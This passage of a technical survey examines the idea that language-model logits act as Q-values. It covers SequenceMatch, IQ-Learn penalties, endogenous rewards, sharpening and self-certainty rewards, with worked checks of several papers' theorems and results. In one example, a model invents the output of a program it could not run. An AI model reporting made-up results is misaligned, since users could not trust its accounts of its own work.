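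They also replace the next-token loss with a version of IQ-Learn's objective in which the logits serve as Q-values. Let r(s,a) = logit(s,a) − γV(s′), where V is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Training then maximizes

E_data[r] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)] − c E_data[r²] − c E_model[r²],

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The last term averages over text that the model itself has recently generated, so the logits also receive a training signal on prefixes that no writer produced. Penalizing rewards on both kinds of text follows LS-IQ.

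Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on web pages and had it continue passages of 256 tokens. In the table, MAUVE measures how closely the generated text resembles human text, with 1 as the best score. Unlikelihood training is an earlier method that penalizes repeated phrases.

| | Next-token training | Next-token training with backspaces | Unlikelihood training | SequenceMatch |
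|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Diversity | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 6.99 | 7.02 | 7.10 | 7.13 |

Adding backspaces to next-token training did not help, so the improvement in MAUVE depended on the new loss. The lead over unlikelihood training was within the margin of error, and the text became no more diverse. Each training step took about five times as long as in next-token training, partly because the model had to generate text.

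A model trained with SequenceMatch answered 56% of multiplication problems correctly, compared with 49% for next-token training and 50% for next-token training with backspaces. In another test, the model was given four partial answers to addition and subtraction problems, each starting with wrong digits. It deleted the wrong digits every time. Two of its four final answers are correct, although the paper reports three.

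### Likelihood plus a penalty on rewards

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does without the backspace and, in its main version, without generated text. It writes IQ-Learn's offline objective as the minimization of

E_data[ −log π(a|s) + λ ( log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )² ].

The first term is the next-token loss. The second is the squared reward, written as a temporal-difference penalty that links the values of neighboring states.

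Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The penalty improved quality slightly and diversity more clearly, with diversity measured by the overlap among a model's own outputs. Adding an entropy bonus to next-token training was a worse way to increase diversity because it reduced accuracy much more.

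They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model to translate English into German, using 285 million examples. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 32.3 to 34.6 with the λ that did best on validation data. All seven values of λ tested between 0.05 and 1 beat next-token training. Each update of the T5 models took 4% to 44% longer than a next-token update.

Generating text during training would have more than doubled the time per step. In a test on GSM8K, doing so increased diversity considerably but barely changed accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that a language model gains little from training on its own mistakes if it cannot undo them. In a toy problem where an agent sometimes slipped off its path, such training raised the success rate by more than 11% when the agent could return, but made much less difference when it couldn't. Adding a backspace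 would make text generation more like the case where the agent could return.

In principle, the offline penalty need not affect the policy. Suppose γ = 1, each prompt has one reference response, and training can set the logits after each prefix independently. Every prefix has only one predecessor, so training can set V(s′) = V(s) + log π(a|s) at each token and choose V(prompt) so that the finished text has a value of zero. Every reward on the reference responses is then zero, whatever the token probabilities. A real network shares its weights across prefixes and can't set every value freely, so the penalty may simply make memorization harder.

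The experiments are consistent with this. On the smallest sets of news summaries, next-token training overfitted, but training with the penalty did not. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead suggest that the penalty helps because it makes each token's training take later tokens into account. Replacing V(s′) with the value of an unrelated prefix would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Next-token training as a special case of IQ-Learn

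Next-token training is equivalent to IQ-Learn with λ set to zero, which removes the penalty. Cundy and Ermon obtained a similar result for a model without backspaces by taking the limit as their penalty goes to zero. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) made this equivalence the central claim of *Beyond Imitation* and concluded that fine-tuning on demonstrations also learns a reward for every token.

The proof starts from IQ-Learn's objective with α = 1 and no penalty on rewards:

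E_data[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)].

The first average gives step t a weight of (1−γ)γ^t. Dividing the whole objective by 1−γ and then setting γ = 1 gives

J(Q) = E_data[ Σ ( Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) ) − V(s₀) ],

where the sum runs over the tokens of a text. Now substitute Q(s_t,a_t) = V(s_t) + log π(a_t|s_t). Each term of the sum becomes log π(a_t|s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}). The values in between cancel, and finished text has a value of zero, so only V(s₀) remains. The last term of the objective cancels it, which leaves

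J(Q) = E_data[ Σ log π(a_t|s_t) ].

This is the next-token objective, so logits that maximize the likelihood of the data also maximize J.

We can check this with the two-token model from earlier, which gives the response AA a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Suppose the soft value is 3 at the start and 5 after the first A. The Q-values of the two tokens are then 2.78 and 4.31, and the rewards are 2.78 − 5 = −2.22 and 4.31 − 0 = 4.31. Without intermediate rounding, the rewards add up to 2.08, and subtracting the starting value of 3 gives −0.92, which is log 0.40. Any other soft values at these two positions would give the same result.

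The usual assumptions that γ = 1 and that transitions are deterministic are not essential. With γ below 1, the same steps give a log-likelihood in which token t has weight γ^t. With stochastic transitions, the values still cancel on average, as Garg and colleagues prove for any environment. The essential assumption is that the rewards are not penalized, because a penalty on the squared reward would put V(s) and V(s′) inside the square, where they don't cancel.

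### What the equivalence leaves open

The equivalence connects the reading of logits as Q-values to an established method of inverse reinforcement learning. But J, like DPO's loss, contains only log-probabilities, so it doesn't change if a constant is added to all the logits at a given state. The trained logits are therefore one of many solutions that differ only by such constants.

The equivalence also holds only because the inverse problem no longer differs from imitation. Without the penalty, V(s′) cancels, so training ignores the transitions between states. The minimax problem over reward and policy also becomes degenerate, because some reward makes the gap in expected reward between expert and learner arbitrarily large unless their frequencies match, in which case the gap is zero for every reward. The proof uses nothing specific to language, so it applies equally to a driving policy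 cloned from recordings.

Wulfmeier and colleagues added up the rewards implied by the logits over each generated response and compared the totals with measures of quality. For summaries of Reddit posts, the rank correlation between total reward and overlap with the reference summary was −0.05 after next-token training and 0.64 with the penalty and some generated text. The corresponding figures were −0.05 and 0.43 for translation, and about zero and 0.17 for correct answers on GSM8K.

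The arbitrary levels could explain the near-zero correlations, because a response's total includes V(prompt), which next-token training does not constrain. The penalty does constrain these levels, and the generated text adds examples of worse responses, so the higher correlations do not come from likelihood alone.

### Rewards from a half-trained checkpoint

Li and colleagues used a fine-tuned model as a source of rewards for further training. The shaping argument allows log π(a|s) as the reward for each token, but log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each earn −6.9, while two tokens with a probability of 0.1 each earn −4.6. A reinforcement learning algorithm would therefore favor short answers. To counter this, they use

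r(s,a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_half is a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token earns a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable.

This reward no longer follows from the equivalence. Subtracting log π_half is not shaping, because the total subtracted over a complete response depends on the response. Summed over a response, the reward has the form of DPO's implicit reward with β = 1 and the half-trained checkpoint as the reference model. The final model is already optimal for that reward under a KL penalty of weight 1 toward the checkpoint. Training it further with a much weaker penalty extends the changes made in the second half of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues set the KL weight to 0.00001, so the length of training probably limits these changes more than the penalty does.

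They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a collection of instructions with answers written by language models, and used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's answers to those of the fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means no improvement. SPIN and GSIL are earlier methods that combine demonstrations with a model's own outputs.

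| Model | SPIN | GSIL | Log-ratio, all at the end | Log-ratio, token by token | Log-probability, no checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2 | 58.1 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.5 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.3 | 59.2 | 46.6 | 61.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.6 |

The token-by-token method also had the highest win rates on the other two sets of instructions, with a range of 55% to 67% across all three. Without the checkpoint, reinforcement learning didn't really improve the answers and often made them worse. A checkpoint from about halfway through fine-tuning worked best. Since GPT-4 judges tend to favor long answers, a comparison at equal length would show how much of the gain comes from removing the preference for short ones.

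Rewarding each token with its own log-ratio should not change what the algorithm optimizes, because the rewards add up to the same total. It removes noise because the algorithm no longer credits a token with rewards that came before it. The gain was 1 to 3 points for three of the models and 14 points for Mistral.

Li and colleagues illustrate the token rewards with a pay calculation. Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, so 45 hours earn her $460. They changed "1.2" to "2.2" in the overtime step and adjusted the later figures to give $510. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens barely changed. Comparison with the checkpoint makes the low reward more informative than a low log-probability, because an error equally improbable under both models would get a reward of zero. But as with DPO's altered salary, one altered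 answer cannot rule out that the second half of fine-tuning may only have made the model more confident.

### A bound on reward error

Li and colleagues also claim that a recovered reward is at least as reliable as the policy it comes from. Let ψ be the penalty on rewards, and suppose it is *μ-strongly convex*, which means that it curves upward at least as steeply as (μ/2)r². Their theorem states that

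‖r̂(π) − r*‖ ≤ ‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖ / μ,

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the learner's and the expert's frequencies of states and actions, r̂(π) is the best reward against policy π in the contest, and r* is the reward at the contest's solution.

The equivalence with next-token training holds only when there is no penalty. Without a penalty, μ is zero and the bound is infinite, so the two results cannot both apply to the same training objective.

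The theorem is also flawed because its proof assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the solution, which a strongly convex penalty usually prevents. Suppose an expert makes a single choice, picking A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared rewards, so μ = 1. The best reward for each action is then the expert's probability minus the learner's. At the solution, the rewards r* are 0.20 for A and −0.20 for B, and the learner picks A with probability 0.60. A learner that copies the expert exactly has zero policy error, so the theorem implies that r̂, the best reward against that learner, equals r*. But r̂ is zero for both actions, while r* is 0.20 and −0.20.

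Measuring the learner's distance from the policy at the solution, rather than from the expert, makes the inequality correct. A smaller μ brings that policy closer to the expert's but weakens the bound. When μ falls from 1 to 0.1, the learner at the solution picks A with probability 0.75, but the factor 1/μ rises from 1 to 10. Neither version of the inequality covers the log-ratio with a half-trained checkpoint, because that checkpoint is not the solution of this contest.

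A further result shows that when a policy gains under the recovered reward, its loss under the true reward is at most 2H times the largest error in any token's reward, where H is the maximum number of tokens. Li and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token could cancel an apparent gain of about 20.

### Whether the recovered reward is unique

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, make the stronger claim that the *endogenous reward*, which comes from applying the inverse soft Bellman operator to a language model's logits, is the only reward of minimal norm, or overall size, that fits the data. They acknowledge that rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by shaping, but argue that the softmax anchors the shaping function because it must normalize the probabilities at every step.

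The reward is unique only under the added assumption that it has the smallest possible norm. Normalization does not make it unique, because the probabilities still sum to one after any per-state shift.

This assumption selects a single reward, but which one depends on the norm. The table gives the rewards with the smallest sum of squares for the two-token model with α = 1 and γ = 1. One column weights every possible token equally, and the other weights each token by how often the model generates it.

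| | Equal weights | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| First token A | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| First token B | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| A after A | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| B after A | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| A after B | 0.78 | −0.19 |
| B after B | −1.41 | −2.38 |

Both rewards make the same model soft-optimal, but writing A after B is good under one and bad under the other. The data give no reason to prefer either norm. Next-token training minimizes neither norm, so applying the operator to a model's actual logits will generally give a third reward.

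Chen and colleagues do not need uniqueness for their own training method. They add a shaping term that contains V, which cancels the V in the endogenous reward and leaves

α log π_base(a|s) + β[ D(s) − γD(s′) ].

Here π_base is the original model, and D(s) is the KL divergence of the policy being trained from a consensus of sampled solutions with verified answers. They report that the method raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MATH from 46.2% to 65.2%. Since the levels of the logits no longer appear in this reward, the gain is not evidence that those levels were meaningful.

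## The claim that pretrained models contain a general reward model, 2025 to 2026

*Beyond Imitation* took its rewards from models fine-tuned on demonstrations. *Generalist Reward Models*, by a different team (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), argues more broadly that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. If this is right, developers would not need preference data or a separate reward model.

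### The endogenous reward

With γ = 1, the inverse soft Bellman operator gives the endogenous reward

r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − α log Σ exp(Q̂(s′,a′)/α),

where Q̂ stands for the logits and s′ is the text after adding token a. Some of the paper's equations divide by α outside the exponential, but this makes no difference at α = 1, the temperature in its experiments. Li and colleagues justify the reward with the equivalence between next-token training and inverse soft Q-learning without a reward penalty.

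If π̂ is the model's policy, each token earns α log π̂(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). Over a complete response y to prompt x, the later soft values cancel as usual:

r̂(x,y) = α log π̂(y|x) + V(x).

The endogenous reward therefore ranks the responses to a prompt by how likely the model is to write them. Calculating it requires no training, and developers can change its criteria by adding an instruction to the prompt, since the instruction changes the probabilities.

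### What the theorems assume

Li and colleagues prove two theorems about the quality of this reward. Both assume that the training text comes from an expert who is soft-optimal for the true reward r*. Under that assumption, the true return of a response is α times its log-probability under the expert, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The assumption therefore guarantees that, among responses to the same prompt, the ones the expert is more likely to write have higher true returns.

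Theorem 1 bounds how much a judge's preferences between two responses can change when r̂ replaces r*. Let ε be the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token after any prefix, and let H be the maximum response length. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability of preferring the first response changes by at most αHε/2. This follows because the log-probability of each response is off by at most Hε and the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4.

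With α = 1, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the two judges' probabilities differ by at most 0.05. But ε is a worst case, so rare tokens can make it large. If the expert uses a token once in a million times and the model gives it a probability of one in ten million, ε is at least 2.3. The bound then exceeds 1 even for a one-token response, so it is useless, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The worst case also includes prefixes that nobody has written. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that changing a few tokens creates a new state, so any reward model trained on finite data has to extrapolate as the policy drifts away from that data.

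Theorem 2 bounds how much true reward the original model and a model trained to maximize r̂ each lose relative to the expert. The bound grows as H²ε for the original model and as Hε for the trained one. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward prevents small errors from compounding.

The proof of the linear bound replaces the soft values in r̂ with the true ones. This changes only the shaping, so it does not affect which policy is optimal. The only remaining error is in the log-probabilities, and it is at most ε per token. This error enters the bound once for the expert's responses and once for the trained model's, which gives 2αHε.

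A smaller upper bound does not prove that the trained model performs better, because the original model may do much better than its own bound. The theorem also measures reward alone, although it assumes an expert who maximizes reward plus entropy. On the expert's objective, the original model π̂ falls short of the expert by α KL(π̂‖π_E), where π_E is the expert's policy and the divergence is over complete responses. This shortfall is at most αHε, so it grows at most linearly with response length even without reinforcement learning.

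Maximizing reward and maximizing reward plus entropy can favor different policies, as the two-token model from earlier shows. Suppose the model matches the expert exactly, α = 1, and the true reward is the log-probability. Its average reward is −1.12 and its entropy is 1.12, which add up to zero. A model that always writes AA has a reward of −0.92 and no entropy, so its reward is 0.20 higher but its reward plus entropy is 0.92 lower. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the expert's variety was valuable or only noise around a preferred answer, and we can't tell which from the training text.

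### Three outcomes of training on the reward

The effect of training a model on its own endogenous reward depends on the rest of the objective. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the original model is already soft-optimal for the reward, so training cannot increase the objective further.

Without the bonus, the objective is an average of fixed scores, so it is highest when the most likely response has all the probability. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, prove a one-token version, in which the best policy always picks the most likely next token. This policy can miss the most likely response. Suppose a response starts with A with probability 0.6 and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways, or starts with B with probability 0.4 and continues in only one way. Picking the most likely token each time gives a response that starts with A and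 has probability 0.06, while the most likely response starts with B and has probability 0.4.

The third possibility is a KL penalty of weight β toward the original model. The solution to the KL-regularized objective is then

π(y|x) ∝ π̂(y|x) exp(α log π̂(y|x)/β) = π̂(y|x)^(1 + α/β).

When β = α, training to the optimum squares the probability of every response and rescales. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, the KL weight that Li and colleagues used, it raises each probability to the power of 101 instead. A response that starts out 1% less probable than another ends up only 0.36 times as probable. Actual training may move the model much less, because it stops before reaching the optimum and because the algorithm they used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), rescales the rewards within each group of sampled responses.

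Li and colleagues argue that a second round of training on a new endogenous reward would not help, because the trained model is already optimal for the reward extracted from it. But the original model is also soft-optimal for the reward extracted from it, so by the same argument, the first round would not help either. With a KL penalty, neither conclusion holds. At β = α, a second round that uses the trained model as both scorer and reference would square the probabilities again, raising the original probabilities to the fourth power.

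The procedure is less circular when one model scores another. Li and colleagues suggest training a small student model on a large teacher's endogenous reward. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the student maximizes −α KL(student‖teacher), so it learns to imitate the teacher on text the student generates. If the scorer is instead the same model with an added instruction, such as to write for children, the best policy is the model's behavior under that instruction, and training makes the model write that way without being told. In both cases, the reward transfers behavior the scorer already has.

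### When likelier responses are better

Huang, Block and colleagues had already analyzed the same KL-regularized problem, with α = 1, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). They use *sharpening* to mean shifting a model toward responses that score highly under a measure of the model's own certainty. Their main measure is the log-probability of the complete response. They do not derive it from inverse reinforcement learning, and they treat the usefulness of likely responses as an assumption to test.

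Sharpening cannot add information to a model, but it can make the information easier to use. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. If the most likely response to a prompt has probability 0.001, it takes about a thousand samples, on average, to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that for some classes of models, every method that samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the average of 1/π̂(most likely response). Sharpening does this sampling during training, so the sharpened model can then produce the response right away.

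Sharpening raises accuracy when the correct answer is the model's most likely one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.56, and using the fifth power instead raises it to 0.97. But if a misconception has probability 0.5, the correct answer 0.3 and two other answers 0.1 each, squaring lowers the chance of a correct answer to 0.25 and the fifth power lowers it to 0.07. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify a model's biases in this way, and suggest adding occasional feedback from people or rules.

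Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest log-probability. Across six tasks and seven models, this was often more accurate than picking the most likely token at each step. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, gave noticeably higher log-probabilities to its correct solutions to MATH problems than to its incorrect ones.

Worthless text can also have high probability. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne searched exhaustively for the likeliest output of a neural translation model and found that for more than half of the sentences it was the empty string. Long texts have their probability spread over many wordings. If a model ends its translation at once with probability 0.001, and each of the 20 tokens in a good translation has probability 0.7, the good translation has probability 0.0008. The empty translation is therefore more likely than the good one, even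 though the model would produce it only once in a thousand attempts.

### The score in the experiments

For the experiments in *Generalist Reward Models*, Li and colleagues multiplied the reward of token t by γ^(t−1) instead of using the plain sum of the token rewards, reasoning that earlier tokens influence later ones. For reinforcement learning and one of the preference tests, γ was 0.95, so the first 90 tokens carry 99% of the total weight in a long response. For RM-Bench, their main test, γ was 0.93 and no weight could fall below 0.03, so the first 49 tokens of a 500-token response carry about half the weight. They do not explain in the appendix why the settings differ.

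Discounting reduces the preference for short answers, because later tokens hardly affect the score. But it also stops the soft values from canceling. With discount γ and no minimum weight, the score of a response is

Σ γ^(t−1) α log π̂(a_t|s_t) + V(x) − (1−γ) Σ γ^(t−2) V(s_t),

where the last sum starts with the second token. If the reward had subtracted γV(s′) instead of V(s′), as the discounted operator does, only V(x) would have remained.

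The score therefore depends on the levels of the logits, which next-token training leaves arbitrary. In the two-token model with γ = 0.95 and all soft values initially zero, AA scores −0.88 and BA scores −1.71. Adding 20 to both logits after A does not change the model's behavior, but it lowers the score of AA to −1.88 and reverses the ranking. Theorem 1 does not cover this score because it is about the undiscounted total. The levels of a real model's logits might carry useful information. Scoring the same responses by discounted log-probability alone would show whether the levels helped or hurt.

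### Results on preference tests

In RM-Bench, a reward model must pick the better of two responses. In the hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style. Li and colleagues calculated the endogenous reward with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with four trained reward models and with three ways of prompting the same Qwen model to judge responses. The table gives accuracy in percent for the most informative comparisons.

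| Method | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork 8B, trained | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron 340B, trained | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Tulu 2 13B, trained with DPO | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 | 37.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen, asked if a response is good | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
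| Qwen, asked which response is better | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |

The endogenous reward matched the best trained model overall without any reward training. Its lead was 0.1 points when averaged over easy, normal and hard pairs. Averaged over the four subjects, it scored 71.5 and Skywork scored 70.1. Its advantage came from chat, and it trailed Skywork in the other three subjects. In math and code, where the better response is usually the correct one, it scored only a few points above the 50% expected from random guessing. The comparison includes only trained models from 2023 and 2024.

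The prompted judges may have done poorly partly because of the answer format. In a third version, Qwen rated responses with whole numbers from 1 to 10 and scored only 15.5% on code. That is far below chance, so ties probably counted as errors. Judging each response separately with "yes" or "no" can also produce ties.

The choice of scorer is a more serious problem for the paper's claim. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an instruction-tuned chat model, and developers usually train such models on preferences too. If its developers did so with a KL penalty of weight β, then at the optimum, a difference of 1 in learned reward between two responses adds 1/β to the difference in their log-probabilities, or 10 at β = 0.1. The endogenous reward of a chat model may therefore recover preferences that people supplied after pretraining. Repeating the test with the pretrained version of the model would show how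 much of the accuracy comes from next-token training.

Li and colleagues also tested whether instructions can change the scorer's criteria. They gave it the many individual preferences in Multifaceted-Bench as instructions. Its accuracy averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for asking Qwen which response was better. The lead ranged from 0.3 to 6.9 points across the five sources of prompts. They then gave the scorer a prompt for one of four professional fields and had it judge pairs from all four. In the table below, rows show the prompt's field and columns show the field of the test pairs.

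| Prompt | Academia | Business | Literature and art | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 76.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| Business | 65.1 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| Literature and art | 32.0 | 32.9 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| Entertainment | 30.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 72.1 |

Each prompt did best in its own field, so the instructions do affect the score. Six of the figures are well below 50%, so in those cases the scorer usually gave the higher score to the response marked as worse. This would make sense if the preferred responses were written to suit their field, since an entertaining answer is unlikely under an academic prompt and vice versa. But matching a response to a prompt's style is easier than judging which of two academic answers is better, and the test does not separate the two abilities.

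### Gains in mathematics

Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, as both the policy and the scorer for reinforcement learning, and kept the scorer fixed during training. The table shows percentage accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 42.3 | 63.0 | 12.1 | 28.4 | 33.0 |
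| After training | 20.4 | 49.4 | 67.4 | 22.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 |

The reward probably did not raise accuracy by scoring correct answers higher, because the discount makes the score depend almost entirely on how a solution begins. With γ = 0.95, the 300th token has a weight of about 0.0000002, so a wrong final answer at that point would not noticeably lower the score.

An example in the paper fits this reading. The problem is to find the smallest positive a for which all the roots of x³ + ax² + ax + 1 are real. Before training, the model derived the right condition on a, then wrote a Python program to solve it. It could not run the program, so it made up an output of 0.0, when the correct answer is 3. After training, it gave a clear solution without code. Ending a habit such as making up program output can raise a model's score by several points without making the model any better at telling which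 answers are correct.

Qwen models can also improve under rewards that carry no information. Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards substantially raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math models but often did nothing for other families such as Llama. *Generalist Reward Models*, which describes its experiments as initial, tests reinforcement learning on only one model and has no random-reward run for comparison.

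Wang and colleagues came closest to a replication. They first fine-tuned a Qwen mathematics model and Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions. They then trained each one using its fine-tuned version's log-probability, averaged over the response's tokens, as the reward. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 44.1% to 48.9% for Qwen, but only from 30.9% to 31.9% for Llama. More than half of Llama's gain came from one test, AIME 2025, and its Minerva score fell.

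Test settings also matter when the gains are this small. Before any training, what appears to be the same Qwen model scored 46.0% on MATH-500 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 63.0% in Li and colleagues'. That difference is about four times the gain from the endogenous reward on the same benchmark.

Chen and colleagues ran the endogenous reward as a baseline for their own method, using the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.9% on MATH and from 64.2% to 71.5% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. DPO reached 48.5% and 66.8%, respectively. They give few details of the setup, and this is another Qwen model. They object that the reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it logically follows, so it can favor familiar-looking errors.

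### Other rewards based on confidence

Several methods reward a model for its own confidence without appealing to inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called Intuitor. Its reward, *self-certainty*, is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's next-token distribution. Intuitor matched GRPO with checked answers on mathematics benchmarks and generalized better to writing code.

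In terms of logits, with α = 1, the self-certainty at one position is V(s) minus the average logit minus the log of the vocabulary size. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change it, and neither does the model's choice of next token. Self-certainty rewards reaching prefixes where the model is confident about the next token, while the log-probability rewards choosing likely tokens. Since such a different measure of confidence also produces gains, the gains do not support the specific claim that logits encode a reward function.

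He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards of this kind, including self-certainty, the average log-probability per token, and majority voting, which rewards a response if its final answer is the most common among several samples. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, majority voting matched or outperformed rewards for correct answers. Later, the model's answers became less accurate while the reward kept rising. Nearly every setting they tried collapsed in this way, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps.

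The failures differed by reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, responses became too short. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removed the incentive to be brief but led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly. These rewards were computed from the model being trained, so its growing confidence fed back into the reward. The fixed scorer of Li and colleagues avoids this feedback, though a fixed score can still favor dull or repetitive text.

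He and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, with the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, as sharpening predicts, the model only became more confident in the answer it already found most likely, whether that answer was right or wrong. The most likely answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. On two problems outside the training data, the answers still changed from wrong to right. Rewarding mostly wrong answers can therefore also raise test scores, so higher scores are weak evidence that a reward can identify correct answers.

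This spillover between problems may also contribute to collapse. He and colleagues found that training on small datasets avoided collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to changes that many problems share and that reinforce one another during training. In its experiments, removing the shared part of the update prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was worse with more training problems and with models that had higher initial entropy.

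### Likely sentences and good writing

Writing is a harder test than mathematics of whether probability measures quality, because mathematics problems usually have one correct answer and writing does not. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on high-quality writing, then trained it further, using the log-probability that the fine-tuned version assigned to each text as the reward. Other language models judged the results, and scores rose on eight of nine writing measures, by up to 5.3 points. But the text also became more predictable and less varied, which the researchers call *triviality bias*.

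They then checked which sentences received higher reward. Three language models picked out the exceptionally good sentences in 10,000 texts. The average log-probability per token was −1.11 in those sentences and −1.08 in the rest, so the reward was slightly lower for the best writing. A model's overall ratings can therefore improve even though its reward is no higher for the sentences judged best.

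Their remedy adds a second term to the reward:

log π_s(a|s) + k (1 − π_s(a|s))^λ log(π_s(a|s)/π_b(a|s)).

Here π_b and π_s are the model before and after fine-tuning on good writing, and k and λ are positive constants. The log-ratio is higher for tokens that fine-tuning made more probable, and the factor in front reduces its effect for tokens that are already near certain. The best sentences now averaged −0.80 and the rest −0.93. When Wang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring sentences in each text, they found 36% of the exceptional ones, compared with 21% using plain log-probability.

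Training with the corrected reward improved all nine writing measures over plain log-probability. It also raised the mathematics averages further, to 50.2% for Qwen and 33.6% for Llama. On LongBench-Write, a test of long texts, the fine-tuned model scored 83.1. Training with log-probability alone raised the score to 84.5, the correction alone lowered it to 76.2, and the two together raised it to 86.3.

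*Beyond Imitation* found nearly the opposite. Its log-ratio improved answers, but its plain log-probability did not. One likely reason is that it summed log-probabilities over a response, which favors short answers, while Wang and colleagues averaged them. The log-ratios also used different starting points. One used a half-trained checkpoint, and the other used the model before any fine-tuning on good writing.

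## What the soft Bellman equation implies about looking ahead, 2025 to 2026

If a language model's logits are Q-values, each token's logit includes the value of all the text that could follow it. A model that writes one token at a time would then take later tokens into account. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) examined this idea by comparing next-token models with models that score complete responses.

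### Converting scores into logits and back

An *energy-based model* gives each complete response y to a prompt x a score R(x,y) and sets

p(y|x) = exp(R(x,y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(R) over all possible responses. The solution to the KL-regularized objective has this form, with R equal to the reward divided by β plus the reference model's log-probability. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as copying a sequence scorer into a next-token model.

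Suppose the score is a sum of token rewards r(s,a). If only the total is known, the end-of-sequence token can receive all of it. The equivalent next-token model has the logits

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s followed by a),

which is the soft Bellman equation for text with α = γ = 1. For the end-of-sequence token, q is simply r. The map in the other direction is the inverse soft Bellman operator,

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(s followed by a).

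The soft value of the prompt is log Z(x).

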